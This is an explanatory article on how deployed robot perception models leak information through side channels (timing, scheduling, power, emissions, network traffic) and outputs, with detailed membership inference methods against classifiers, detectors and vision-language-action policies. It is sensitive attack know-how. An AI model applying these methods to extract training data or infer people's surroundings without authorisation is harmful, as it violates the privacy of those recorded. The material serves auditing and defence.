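# Side channels and output leakage in deployed robot perception systems

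## What a deployed perception model reveals, and who can observe it

Robot perception software turns readings from cameras, laser scanners and other sensors into information a machine can act on, such as which objects are nearby, how they are moving and where the robot is. Neural networks now do most of this work. A network has an architecture, which is the number, type and order of its layers, and weights, which are numbers that developers fit using large collections of example data. Once a manufacturer sells machines containing the trained network, or offers it as a web service, people outside the company can observe it running.

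A deployed perception model can reveal more than its manufacturer intended, through output leakage or side channels. Output leakage is information about the model or its data that someone can infer from the model's ordinary outputs. A side channel is an unintended, measurable effect of a computation, such as its duration or emissions, that depends on something secret. The *side channel* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists execution time, memory, power consumption and electromagnetic emanations as examples, and cryptographic keys among the usual targets. In a robot, the secret may instead be a photograph from the training set, the model's weights, or the street the robot is in.

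The inference interface is every point where a running model takes inputs and returns results. A robot has many of these points, and a single camera frame passes through most of them.

### One camera frame in a delivery robot

A small delivery robot is on a pavement, with a pedestrian and a parked bicycle ahead. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) divides a car's vision system into sensing, data processing, perception and output generation, and the robot's vision system has much the same stages.

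In the first stage, preprocessing, software decodes the frame, corrects lens distortion and resizes the picture to the network's input dimensions. The resulting array of numbers normally stays in memory, but this stage still has side effects. A detailed picture can take longer to decode than a picture of a blank wall, and copying the data changes the contents of the cache, the small, fast memory that programs on the same processor share.

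The detector then proposes many candidate boxes, each with scores for "pedestrian", "bicycle" and so on. Many detectors do nearly the same arithmetic for a crowded street as for an empty one, so the total duration of this step reveals little about the scene. The step reveals more about the model, because the layers run in a fixed order that shapes the timing patterns of memory accesses, power draw and electromagnetic emissions. The finer detail of the power draw also depends on the numbers the chip is multiplying, including the model's weights.

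Most of the candidate boxes overlap. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates around each object, and its running time can vary with the number of candidates. The remaining boxes go to the robot's other programs, in many robots through the Robot Operating System (ROS), middleware that passes messages between programs, called nodes. A node publishes on a named topic, and any number of other nodes can subscribe to that topic, according to ROS's *Understanding topics*. Together, the topics form the robot's message bus. The standard message for a detection, ROS's *Detection2D*, contains a box, the class probabilities and an optional identity number, but not the image. Inside it, ROS's *ObjectHypothesis* pairs a class with a score that by convention lies between 0 and 1, so a subscriber might receive the class "pedestrian", a score of 0.84 and the box's position and size.

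A tracker matches boxes from frame to frame and keeps the same identity number on each pedestrian. Its output is a short history of who moved where, and its workload tends to grow with the number of objects in view.

Localization estimates the robot's pose, meaning its position and heading on a map. Some robots do this from camera images. Many wheeled robots use a laser scanner and a method called adaptive Monte Carlo localization (AMCL), which keeps a cloud of guessed positions and favours those that fit the scan. ROS's *beluga_amcl*, one implementation, publishes the estimated pose, its uncertainty and the whole cloud of guesses. The default settings in *AMCL* from Nav2, a navigation package for ROS, allow between 500 and 2,000 guesses and trigger an update only after the robot has moved 25 centimetres or turned about 11 degrees. The computing load therefore partly reflects the robot's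 situation, because a parked robot skips the updates and a robot whose position is uncertain may use more guesses.

In the last stage, a planner publishes a velocity command, a few numbers for straight-line motion and turning, and the robot brakes. If the controller is a separate machine, the command crosses a network as packets. The motors draw current, make noise and emit radio interference, and anyone on the pavement can see the robot stop.

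### Covert channels and data breaches

A side channel is easy to confuse with a covert channel, which NIST defines as a channel that lets two cooperating entities pass information in violation of a system's security policy. Both can use the same physical effect, but a side channel involves no cooperation. In what NIST calls a *covert timing channel*, one party varies its use of a resource so that another party can detect the change in response time. For example, malicious code in the delivery robot's camera driver could create a covert channel by slowing the processor to signal a 1 and leaving it alone to signal a 0. If the tracker slows down because the street is crowded, and another program detects this, the channel is a side channel because nobody is signalling.

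In a plain data breach, such as copying a weights file from a badly configured server, the attacker reads the secret directly and does not have to infer it. Gupta and Passerone define data exfiltration as the unauthorized removal or theft of data through phishing, malware or compromised storage, but they also list side-channel leakage among its mechanisms, so the term is not used uniformly. A single attack can also combine these methods. *Inferring Sensitive Events in Multi-Mode Cyber-Physical Systems via Scheduling Side Channels* (Cai, 2026) assumes the attacker cannot steal data directly and has a program infer a vehicle's route from the timing of the program's own work. If that program has no network connection, it can send its conclusions out through a covert channel.

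### Four secrets and five observers

A deployed perception model can reveal its training data, its architecture, its weights and the robot's current surroundings, and these secrets belong to different people. Training data may show the inside of somebody's home, or may be a collection of demonstrations that a company paid for. The architecture is often a variant of a published one, and knowing it makes the model cheaper to copy. The weights are expensive to produce, and anyone who has them can run the model without paying and search for inputs that fool it for as long as they like. The robot's surroundings don't depend on how the model was built, so retraining it will not remove this kind of leak. Information about the surroundings loses value quickly because they change by the second, but a burglar needs to learn only once that a house is empty.

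The first observer is a customer who queries a cloud service. This customer has black-box access, which means they can submit inputs and see outputs but can't see the weights or code. Gupta and Passerone judge that copying a model or testing what data it was trained on relies mainly on repeated remote queries, which makes these attacks easier to scale than attacks that require someone near the hardware.

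A subscriber to the message bus can observe more, because it receives the robot's intermediate results as well as its final ones. Encryption and access control are off by default in ROS 2, the current version of ROS. The subscriber can read the robot's position directly from the bus, but would have to use the model's scores to infer other information, such as what the training set contained.

A program that observes the robot from the same computer may be part of a third-party application or a compromised software library. In Cai's threat model, this program is unprivileged. It cannot read another program's memory or raise its own priority, but it can record when its own jobs start and finish and which processor core they run on. Those records change when the robot's workload changes. Gupta and Passerone place some side-channel attacks among those that generally need privileged access or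 sustained physical proximity. Cai's observer has neither, so observation through scheduling, at least, requires less access.

The network observer monitors the link between machines. *Can You Still See Me?* (2022) considers an insider, such as a technician, who eavesdrops between a robot and its controller, and assumes that the link already uses TLS, the encryption that also protects web pages. Encryption hides the content of packets but not their timing or direction, and it hides their size only if someone adds padding. *On the Feasibility of Fingerprinting Collaborative Robot Network Traffic* (2023) reports that such traffic traces can be enough to tell one robot action from another.

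Finally, a person holding the device can attach a probe to the power supply, place an antenna over the chip and repeat the same input thousands of times. This person is often the lawful owner, who could try to extract the model's weights but could also be a victim if the device leaks information about its surroundings. Some emissions travel further than arm's length. *Reconstructing Robot Operations via Radio-Frequency Side-Channel* (2022), for example, uses the unintentional radio emissions of a robot in normal operation.

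The table assumes encrypted network links and gives each observer only the access that comes with the position.

| Channel | Cloud customer | Bus subscriber | Program on the same computer | Network observer | Person holding the device |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, boxes, confidence scores | Whatever the service returns | Yes | Only if it joins the bus | No | Whatever the device displays or exports |
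| Pose and motion commands | Rarely | Yes | Only if it joins the bus | No | Roughly, by watching the robot |
| Running time (how long a computation takes) | Response time, blurred by network delay | Gaps between messages | Yes, through delays to its own jobs | Gaps between packets | Yes, precisely |
| Scheduling (when, and on which core, each program runs) | No | No | For its own jobs | No | Only by running code on the device |
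| Cache use (which data occupies the shared fast memory) | No | No | Indirectly, through the speed of its own memory accesses | No | Only by running code on the device |
| Power draw (the current a chip or motor takes) | No | No | Only where software can read a power sensor | No | Yes |
| Electromagnetic emissions (fields from chips, wires and motors) | No | No | No | No | Yes, and sometimes a bystander |
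| Network traffic (size, timing and direction of packets) | Its own requests | Messages sent to it | Rarely | Yes | Yes, on a network they control |

### Vision-language-action models and the cloud

The delivery robot has a separate program for each step, so each step has its own output. A vision-language-action model (VLA) merges many of these steps, taking camera images and a spoken or written instruction and producing the robot's action. Many VLAs write the action as a short string of discrete symbols, or tokens, each with a probability. Software then converts the tokens into motion. *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates attacks that need the token probabilities from attacks that need only the finished action. Even if the manufacturer withholds the probabilities, anyone standing beside the robot can observe the action.

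Peng and colleagues also expect VLAs to retain more of their training data than chatbots do, because developers often fine-tune VLAs for many passes over a fairly small set of demonstrations. However, their black-box attack assumes that the attacker can give the model a recorded image with the original instruction and receive the exact numbers of the resulting action. A passer-by who films a robot arm can only estimate those numbers and has little control over what the robot's camera sees.

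Hosting the model in the cloud puts its weights, and the chip that runs them, beyond the reach of the person holding the device, but it also exposes the robot's surroundings to the provider and lets a network observer see packets that an on-board model would not send. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 96 papers on robots built around large pretrained models, counts cloud services, telemetry and external memory as parts of the robot system, and finds that practical systems increasingly depend on third-party components and closed interfaces. Its examples include a vacuum robot that exchanges obstacle information and motor commands with a language model in the cloud, and remote object detection, where the robot may send far more of the scene than the detector needs. Encryption in transit does not hide that extra detail from the provider, which has to be able to use the picture.

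### Confidence scores and how researchers grade an attack

A confidence score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that a model attaches to a label or box as an estimate of how likely that output is to be correct. A classifier computes a raw value for each class, and a function called softmax converts these values into scores: it raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each raw value and divides each result by the total. Suppose the raw values for one box are 4 for pedestrian, 2 for cyclist and 1 for bollard. The powers are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7, so the rounded scores are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Many detectors instead score each class separately, in which case the scores need not add up to 1. Labels with a score of 0.84 are not necessarily right 84% of the time.

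From the label alone, an observer learns only that pedestrian came first. With the full scores, the observer can also work out by how much, because the logarithm of the ratio between the top two scores equals the gap between their raw values, here 2. Training tends to widen that gap for training examples. If repeated training on this frame pushed the raw value for pedestrian from 4 to 6, its score would rise from 0.84 to 0.98.

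Membership inference, the attempt to decide whether a given record was in a model's training set, can exploit a model's higher confidence on records it was trained on. The simplest test treats a high confidence score as evidence of membership. Researchers often grade such a test by its AUC, the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. Suppose three frames from the training set score 0.98, 0.90 and 0.70, and three new frames score 0.85, 0.60 and 0.55. The member scores higher in eight of the nine possible member/non-member pairs, all except 0.70 against 0.85, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

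A test with a good AUC can still be too unreliable to support an accusation that a company used a particular recording. If 100 of 10,000 household recordings were in the training set, a test that finds half of the members but wrongly flags 10% of the rest will flag 50 recordings correctly and 990 wrongly. A stricter test might find only 20 members but flag just 0.1% of the rest, about 10 recordings, so about two-thirds of its flags would be correct. Researchers therefore also report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, which is the share of members a test finds while wrongly flagging very few non-members.

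AUC and the detection rate at a low false-positive rate can rank the same results in opposite order. Peng and colleagues tested an attack on two vision-language-action models, π0-fast and OpenVLA, using one set of robot demonstrations. It reached an AUC of 0.97 against π0-fast and 0.91 against OpenVLA. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it identified 19% of the training examples for π0-fast and 57% for OpenVLA.

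## Inferring training images from labels and confidence scores

Membership inference tests whether an image the attacker already has was in a model's training set. A householder might use it to find out whether a manufacturer trained on video that its cleaning robot recorded in her living room. An auditor might use it to check for street photographs that a company promised to delete. The attack reveals nothing new about what an image shows, but its presence in the training set can be evidence of a broken promise and is sometimes sensitive in itself. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model trained on cancer patients' data, where showing that a person's record was in the training set also shows that the person has cancer.

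Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, describe membership inference as a game. A challenger trains a model on images drawn from some population, then flips a coin to choose between an image from the training set (a member) and a fresh image from the same population. The attacker receives the chosen image with its correct label, may query the model and draw more images from the population, and must then guess whether the image is a member. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) still uses this game almost unchanged. Half of the challenge images are members, so blind guessing is right half the time. Members and non-members come from the same population, so they differ only in whether the model was trained on them. Real cases often have neither the even split nor the shared population.

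The argument that an attacker can win this game has three premises:

- The model fits its training images better than it fits new ones.
- The inference interface lets an outsider observe how good the fit is.
- The attacker can tell a good fit that comes from training from a good fit that comes from an easy image.

### How much better models fit their training images

In training, a model learns some patterns that help with all similar images and, through overfitting, some that help only with the images in its training set. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, showed that commercial machine-learning services can leak information this way. They used Google's and Amazon's services in their default settings to train models on sets of 10,000 retail transactions. They could then distinguish training records from other records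 with a median accuracy of 94% for Google's models and 74% for Amazon's.

More careful training considerably shrinks the difference between a model's confidence on training images and on new ones. The usual measure of fit is the loss, the negative logarithm of the model's score for the correct label, so a score of 0.98 gives a loss of 0.02 and a score of 0.84 gives 0.17. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. Their baseline model labelled 99.9% of its training images and 93.6% of new images correctly, but its average loss on new images was 71 times its loss on training images. Adding common measures against overfitting, such as distorting the training images in more varied ways and switching off random parts of the network during training,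 cut the ratio to 1.9 and slightly raised accuracy on new images. When they started from a network already trained on a large general collection, the ratio fell to 1.4.

The leak shrank as well. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, their strongest attack found 10.3% of the baseline model's training images, 2.7% after the measures against overfitting, and 0.5% with the pretrained network. The result most relevant to robots comes from about 52,000 photographs of German traffic signs. Even the baseline model for these had a loss ratio of only 1.4. The same attack found 0.27% of its training images, and 0.11% with the pretrained network. Random guessing would find 0.1%.

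Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on deliberately altered images to make it harder to fool, can increase the leak. Gupta and Passerone report that membership inference works particularly well on models trained this way, and that the leak grows as the models become more robust. A manufacturer that trains its cameras' software to resist doctored road signs may therefore make its training images easier to identify. Good average performance also does little to protect unusual images. Carlini and colleagues found that, at low false-positive rates, their CIFAR-10 models leaked more than models trained on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, although the CIFAR-10 models did better on new images.

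### Separating training from easiness

The simplest test, which Carlini and colleagues credit to Yeom and colleagues, classifies an image as a member of the training set if its loss is below a threshold. On a CIFAR-10 model, this test was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which it rated most likely to be members. Among the 1% with the highest loss, it was always right to classify the image as a non-member. A low loss is weak evidence of membership because almost any competent detector gives a high score to a large, well-lit pedestrian in the middle of the frame, whether or not the developers trained it on that picture.

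In Shokri and colleagues' attack, the attacker trains several "shadow models" to imitate the target, using data the attacker controls, so it is known exactly which records each model was trained on. The attacker collects the shadow models' outputs, labels each "in" or "out" according to whether the record was in that model's training set, and trains a classifier to tell the two apart. The attacker then queries the real target and passes its output to the classifier. The shadow data should resemble the target's training data, but the attacker doesn't need the original records. With purely synthetic shadow data, Shokri and colleagues still reached 90% accuracy against the Google models.

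This method learns what members look like in general, or within one class. It doesn't ask how easy one particular picture is. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) notes that setting a separate threshold for each record greatly improves membership inference, and the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) of Carlini and colleagues does this in a systematic way. The attacker trains many shadow models, half of them with the disputed image in the training set and half without it, and records the score that each one gives to the correct label. Raw scores bunch up near 0 and 1, so the attacker first stretches each score *p* onto an open-ended scale:

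*z* = log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

On this scale the scores roughly follow two bell curves. One has mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁ and describes the shadow models trained with the image. The other has mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ and describes those trained without it. The attacker queries the target once, converts its score to *z*, and compares the heights of the two curves at that point:

Λ = N(*z*; μ₁, σ₁) / N(*z*; μ₀, σ₀)

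N is the height of the bell curve. The attacker concludes that the image was in the training set if Λ exceeds a threshold, which sets the test's false positive rate.

If the target gives the label "pedestrian" a score of 0.98, *z* is 3.9. For an image where the pedestrian is dim and half-hidden, *z* might average 4 in shadow models trained with the image and 2 in those trained without it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. Λ is then about 6, so the score is about six times as likely if the image is a member. If the pedestrian is large and well lit, training on the image makes little difference, so the averages might be 4.2 and 4.0. Λ is then about 0.96, which is almost no evidence either way. The loss test would treat the two images identically because the target gives both the same score.

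Carlini and colleagues compared these tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. On CIFAR-10, the tests have nearly the same overall accuracy but widely different detection rates.

| Test | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Members found at 0.1% false positives, CIFAR-10 | Members found at 0.1% false positives, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
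| Shadow models (Shokri and colleagues) | 59.6% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| Likelihood ratio (Carlini and colleagues) | 63.8% | 8.4% | 27.6% |

The likelihood-ratio results required 256 shadow models. A CIFAR model takes about six minutes to train, so the whole set takes roughly a day on one machine. Imitating a large perception model 256 times would take far more computation. Newer methods need less. *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* describes a test that can work with a single comparison model. In *Imitative Membership Inference Attack*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) train a few models to copy the target's behaviour closely, and report better results than earlier attacks with under 5% of the computation. The attacker also needs suitable images, which may be a tighter limit than computing power, because images from inside a particular factory are harder to collect than street scenes.

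### Labels without scores

A manufacturer could respond by removing the scores and returning only labels. Choquette-Choo and colleagues begin with the least an attacker could do in that case, which is to call every correctly labelled image a member and every wrongly labelled one a non-member. With equal numbers of members and non-members, the accuracy of this "gap attack" is

1/2 + (training accuracy − test accuracy) / 2

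For the baseline CIFAR-10 model of Jebreel and Sánchez, this comes to about 53%, barely better than a coin toss.

An attacker who can send repeated queries can do better by making small changes to the image and watching whether the label changes. In a simple linear classifier, the score depends directly on how far the image lies from the boundary between two labels, so measuring that distance gives the same information as the score. Choquette-Choo and colleagues expected this relationship to hold approximately in deep networks too. They rotated and shifted images, added random noise, or searched for the smallest change that altered the label, and treated images that kept their labels under larger changes as more likely to have been in the training set. Their search for the smallest change did at least as well as an attack that used the full scores. It also worked almost equally well against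 MemGuard, a defence that adds noise to the scores but leaves the labels unchanged.

These experiments favoured the attacker, because the models had small training sets and overfitted heavily, and half of the test images were members. *OSLO* (2024) observes that label-only attacks typically need many queries and struggle to find members at low false-positive rates. Withholding scores therefore makes the attack harder and probably prevents many confident identifications of members, although the model still fits members more closely than non-members. It gives more protection on a robot than on an open web service, because a subscriber who can only listen to the message bus cannot send altered copies of a picture, and someone who holds a printed photograph in front of the camera also changes the lighting, angle and background.

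The two groups got different results from distorting images during training. Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that it can make membership easier to infer, because a model can also overfit to the distorted copies and an attacker can query those. Jebreel and Sánchez found that combinations of measures that included more varied distortion reduced the leak, even though their attack also queried shifted and mirrored copies. A developer can't assume that distortion alone will help, and would have to test the whole training procedure.

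### Detectors and their many boxes

A classifier returns one set of scores per image, but a detector may return hundreds of boxes, and the number varies by image. The correct output for an image is a list of objects, so there is no single score to insert into the likelihood ratio. The positions of the boxes are further evidence of whether an image was in the training set, because a detector tends to place boxes more consistently on images it was trained on.

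Park and Kang (2020), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Object Detection Models*, presented the first black-box membership inference attack on object detectors. They trained a shadow detector and turned its output for each image into a picture they called a canvas. On a black background of 300 by 300 pixels, the attacker draws a square at the centre of each predicted box, with a brightness that depends on the box's confidence score. The best version drew all squares the same size, so that large objects didn't dominate, and replaced each score *s* with −log(1 − *s*). This turns scores of 0.9 and 0.9999, which would look almost equally bright, into 2.3 and 9.2. They then trained an ordinary image classifier to tell canvases of training images from canvases of new ones.

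The canvas method was right 71% of the time against SSD300, a detector that predicts boxes and labels in one step, and 67% of the time against Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then labels them. A conventional classifier given the raw list of coordinates and scores was right 66% and 60% of the time, respectively. When Park and Kang trained SSD300 with mirroring as the only image distortion, the attack's accuracy rose to 90%. That detector was badly overfitted. Its mean average precision, a standard detection score out of 100, was 92 on training images and 59 on new ones.

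Park and Kang's attack was 71% accurate against a detector trained on the INRIA pedestrian photographs, even though the detector performed almost equally well on training and new images (91 against 88). That figure overstates the leak, because the collection has 614 training images and only 288 test images, so an attacker who called every image a member would be right 68% of the time. Park and Kang also report the average of the success rates on members and non-members, which is 63%, still above the 50% expected from guessing.

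The attacker didn't need to know the detector's design. The attack was still 57% to 69% accurate when the shadow detectors had a different design from the target. The data mattered more than the design, and accuracy fell to between 49% and 54% when either the shadow or the target used synthetic pictures of text and the other used ordinary photographs.

These are early results on detectors from the mid-2010s, and Park and Kang did not report detection rates at low false-positive rates. Their attacker could also change the detector's settings, and turned off the final non-maximum suppression to see every overlapping box. A subscriber to a robot's message bus normally sees only the boxes that remain after suppression, and so misses much of the scatter that the canvas records. Customers who can adjust the suppression threshold through a manufacturer's cloud interface can recover that scatter.

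### Segmentation, lidar and vision-language models

A segmentation model labels every pixel, for example as road, kerb or person, so it returns far more numbers per image than a detector. *Segmentations-Leak* (2019) found that single pixels give weak evidence and that a successful attack has to combine evidence over a patch or a whole image. The combined evidence can be strong. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Semantic Segmentation Models* (Chobola, Usynin and Kaissis, 2022) concluded that segmentation models can be considerably more vulnerable than classifiers under some assumptions about the attacker.

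*Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Medical Image Segmentation Using Latent Transform Networks* (2026) reports that an attack on its full protected system had an AUC of 0.473, about the same as guessing, but that the system leaked measurably once the researchers removed one component. An AUC near 0.5 doesn't rule out serious exposure of a few people. Carlini and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack that identifies 0.1% of training-set members with certainty and guesses about everyone else, and calculate that its AUC would be only about 0.51.

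The evidence for lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, is less direct. *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (2024) describes a membership study on navigation policies that take lidar readings as input. These policies choose movements, whereas lidar detectors return boxes around objects, so a successful attack on one is little evidence that the same attack would work on the other.

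Vision-language models take a picture and a question and answer in words, and some robots use them to describe a scene or choose a task. Their answers are open-ended, so the attacker needs another way to measure fit. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Vision-Language Models*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) used the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of words is. The model divides its raw values by the temperature before softmax, so a temperature of 2 would reduce the 0.84 score of the earlier pedestrian example to 0.63. They measured how sensitive the model's answers were to temperature across a set of samples that were either all members or all non-members. With sets of only five samples, they reached an AUC above 0.8 against LLaVA, an openly available model. *Single-Sample Black-Box Membership Inference Attack against Vision-Language Models via Cross-modal Semantic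 Alignment* (2026) addresses the harder case in which the attacker has one sample. Models that also produce robot actions have another kind of output, the robot's movement.

### When most accusations are wrong

As the earlier example of household recordings showed, most accusations can be wrong when members are rare. The guessing game avoids this problem because half of its images are members. If only one image in a hundred is a member, a test that finds 10% of members and wrongly flags 1% of non-members is right in about 9% of its accusations. In general, if π is the share of members, *T* the true-positive rate and *F* the false-positive rate, the share of correct accusations is

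π*T* / (π*T* + (1 − π)*F*)

An attacker can make fewer false accusations by flagging only the images most likely to be training members. On CIFAR-10, the likelihood-ratio attack of Carlini and colleagues identified 2.2% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.001%. If one in a hundred candidate images were a member, about 96% of those flagged would be correct. The attack misses nearly all members, but people identified this way would still have good reason to complain. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) argues that this focus on confident identifications also fits the law, citing the "reasonably likely" standard for singling people out under EU data protection rules and recent guidance from the UK regulator.

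That reply holds only if the attacker can set the threshold accurately. Researchers often set it using the target model's own training images, which a real attacker doesn't have. Jebreel and Sánchez first did the same, aiming for a false-positive rate of 0.001%, and saw no false accusations. They then set the threshold using only shadow models. When one image in a hundred was a member and the measures against overfitting were in place, the average share of accusations that were correct on CIFAR-10 fell to 67%, and to 49% with the pretrained network. For traffic signs, it was 59% for the baseline model and 26% with the pretrained network, and the attack found fewer than one member in 2,000.

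Which images the attack flagged as training data also depended on random choices made during training. Jebreel and Sánchez repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment 12 times, changing only the random seed. The attack flagged 4,833 images in at least one run but only 367 in all 12. The overall ranking of images from least to most exposed varied less between runs. A company could use such a ranking to find broad groups of images at risk, but shouldn't treat the flagged list from one run as complete.

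The base rate also depends on who is asking. A householder who knows that a company uploaded her video, and that its terms allowed training, may reasonably start from even odds. Positive results from the test that were right 9% of the time would then be right 91% of the time. For someone searching a large collection, *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) directly controls the share of accusations that are wrong, instead of the false-positive rate.

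The strongest reply, at least for robots, is that an attacker rarely has just one image. A household robot may record the same rooms every day, and the company is likely to train on many of those recordings or none. If the images provide independent evidence, their likelihood ratios multiply. One image with a ratio of 1.5 is very weak evidence, but twenty such images have a combined ratio of about 3,300, enough to raise the probability of membership from 1% to about 97%. Hu and colleagues used the same principle with sets of five, and an attacker could pool evidence across a person, a building or a whole fleet. Deciding whether a whole collection was used for training is called dataset inference, and the evidence can include a model's running time as well as its answers.

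Pooling results from many images can show that a company probably used recordings from a particular warehouse, but not which recordings. The calculation also assumes that the images are independent, so twenty consecutive frames of the same sofa may provide little more evidence than one. Images from different days and rooms would be much better evidence.

### Comparison images from another time or place

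Pooling averages out random errors, but a consistent difference between the suspect images and the comparison images accumulates as real evidence does. Suppose a company trained its model on summer recordings, and a researcher uses recordings from the following winter as non-members. The model may give the winter images lower scores because of snow and low sun. If this alone produces a likelihood ratio of 1.5 per image in favor of membership, twenty summer images will give a combined ratio of about 3,300, whether or not those images were in the training set.

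If a benchmark separates members from non-members by date or source, a classifier could score well on it by recognising the season or the camera, without ever querying the target model. Robot data tends to have this problem because manufacturers train on what the fleet has already recorded, and the obvious non-members are later recordings, perhaps from new cities and newer cameras. Park and Kang took members from each collection's training part and non-members from its test part, so any consistent difference between the two parts would have counted as leakage.

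Jebreel and Sánchez cite earlier warnings that an evaluation can overstate or understate the real leak unless its data resembles the target's training data. The survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (2025) describes a revised dataset-level attack that performs better because it reduces the influence of irrelevant differences between the suspect and comparison collections.

The objection doesn't apply to the main experiments of Carlini and colleagues or of Jebreel and Sánchez, who assigned images to the training set at random. A manufacturer could do the same by setting aside a random share of the recordings from each site before training. An outside auditor usually can't arrange this, but can check whether the suspect and comparison images can be told apart without the model. If they can, the auditor needs comparison images from the same rooms, cameras and weeks before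 a high score can count as evidence of training.

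## Inferring training demonstrations from a robot's actions

A robot's action can be much stronger evidence about its model's training than a detector's correct label for an easy picture. Suppose someone steers a robot arm towards a cup, and a company uses the recording, or demonstration, to train a policy, a model that chooses a robot's actions. There are many good ways to reach for a cup, but at one moment this person happened to move the arm 2.3 centimetres forward and 0.4 to the left. If the policy gives almost exactly those numbers for the camera image from that moment, it probably learned them from that recording.

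Robot actions are continuous, so an attacker can measure how closely a policy's action matches a recorded one. They also have few dimensions, often just seven for an arm (six for movement and one for the gripper), whereas a written answer can be worded correctly in many ways. Imitation learning trains a policy to copy demonstrations, so the recorded action is the exact training target. Each demonstration also contains a long series of actions, so an attacker can combine weak evidence from many moments.

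### A test with half the demonstrations held back

Peng and colleagues tested this idea on VLAs with LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks. For each of its four task sets, they split the demonstrations in half, fine-tuned the models on one half, and kept the other half as non-members. Each training half had 190 to 226 demonstrations. On one set, they fine-tuned OpenVLA on about 3.2 million single-step examples from 216 demonstrations, roughly 15,000 per demonstration, so the model trained on each step many times.

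The attacker may have either a single step, consisting of a camera image, an instruction and the recorded action, or a whole demonstration. Peng and colleagues call these a sample and a trajectory. For each task set, they tested 10,000 member and 10,000 non-member steps, then 100 member and 100 non-member demonstrations.

As with photographs, if the two halves already differed before training, that difference could have looked like leakage. Peng and colleagues report that, on one task set, the action-error test described below had an AUC of 0.50 before fine-tuning, which is no better than chance. The AUC rose to 0.80 after 1,000 training steps and 0.91 after 3,000, so the difference the test detected came from training.

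### Scoring a step or a trajectory

Each test produces a score, and a higher score is stronger evidence of membership. If the attacker can see the probabilities of the action tokens, the simplest score is the average log-likelihood of the recorded action:

*s* = (1/*L*) Σ log *p*(*y*ⱼ | *o*, *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ⱼ₋₁)

Here *o* is the image, *x* is the instruction, and *y*₁ to *y*_L are the *L* tokens of the recorded action. If the recorded action has two tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the score is −0.16. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 would give −0.80.

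Without the probabilities, the attacker can compare the model's finished action *â* with the recorded action *a*, adding up the differences over all the numbers in the action:

*s* = −Σ |*â*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ|

For a whole demonstration of *T* steps, the attacker can average either score over the steps. Peng and colleagues also tried two scores that don't use the recorded actions at all. Smoothness measures how much the model's action changes from one step to the next:

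*s* = −(1/(*T* − 1)) Σ ‖*â*ₜ − *â*ₜ₋₁‖

Curvature measures how much that change itself varies:

*s* = −(1/(*T* − 2)) Σ ‖*â*ₜ − 2*â*ₜ₋₁ + *â*ₜ₋₂‖

The bars stand for the length of the difference, and the sums start at the second and third steps respectively. Both scores are based on the idea that a model may act more steadily when reproducing a demonstration it learned.

For example, a demonstration might consist of three recorded actions that move the robot's arm forward by 3, 4 and 5 centimetres. Given the recorded images, a policy trained on this demonstration outputs 3.1, 4.0 and 4.9, while a policy trained on other demonstrations outputs 2.4, 4.6 and 4.2.

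- **Action error:** the trained policy is off by 0.1, 0 and 0.1, an average of 0.07, so its score is −0.07. The other policy is off by 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8, so its score is −0.67.
- **Smoothness:** the trained policy's actions change by 0.9 both times, for a score of −0.9. The other policy's actions change by 2.2 and then 0.4, for a score of −1.3.

Smoothness is the less reliable clue because it is measured without using the demonstrator's actions. If the recorded actions had been 3, 7 and 3, a policy that copied them perfectly would score −4, and the demonstration would appear not to have been in the training set.

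### Results for three models

The table shows average AUCs over the four task sets. All the tests use the recorded images, and all except the generic-prompt test use the original instruction. The third model, π0.5, generates actions by a different method, so Peng and colleagues used the model's training loss instead of token likelihood.

| Test | Other information needed | OpenVLA | π0-fast | π0.5 |
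|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token likelihood, one step | Recorded action, token probabilities | 0.809 | 1.000 | 0.883 (training loss) |
| Confidence, one step | Token probabilities | 0.842 | 0.684 | – |
| Confidence with a generic prompt, one step | Token probabilities | 0.501 | 0.536 | – |
| Action error, one step | Recorded action | 0.923 | 0.973 | 0.930 |
| Action error, whole demonstration | Recorded action | 1.000 | 0.973 | 1.000 |
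| Smoothness, whole demonstration | None | 0.999 | 0.608 | 0.574 |
| Curvature, whole demonstration | None | 0.999 | 0.720 | 0.642 |

For OpenVLA, the final action reveals more about whether a step was in the training data than the token probabilities do. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, action error identified 58% of member steps on average, while token likelihood identified only 5%. Withholding probabilities would therefore do little to protect this model. Finer action tokens don't solve the problem either. When Peng and colleagues raised the number of values each token could take from 64 to 512, the AUC of the likelihood test fell from 0.91 to 0.76, but the AUC of action error stayed between 0.90 and 0.93.

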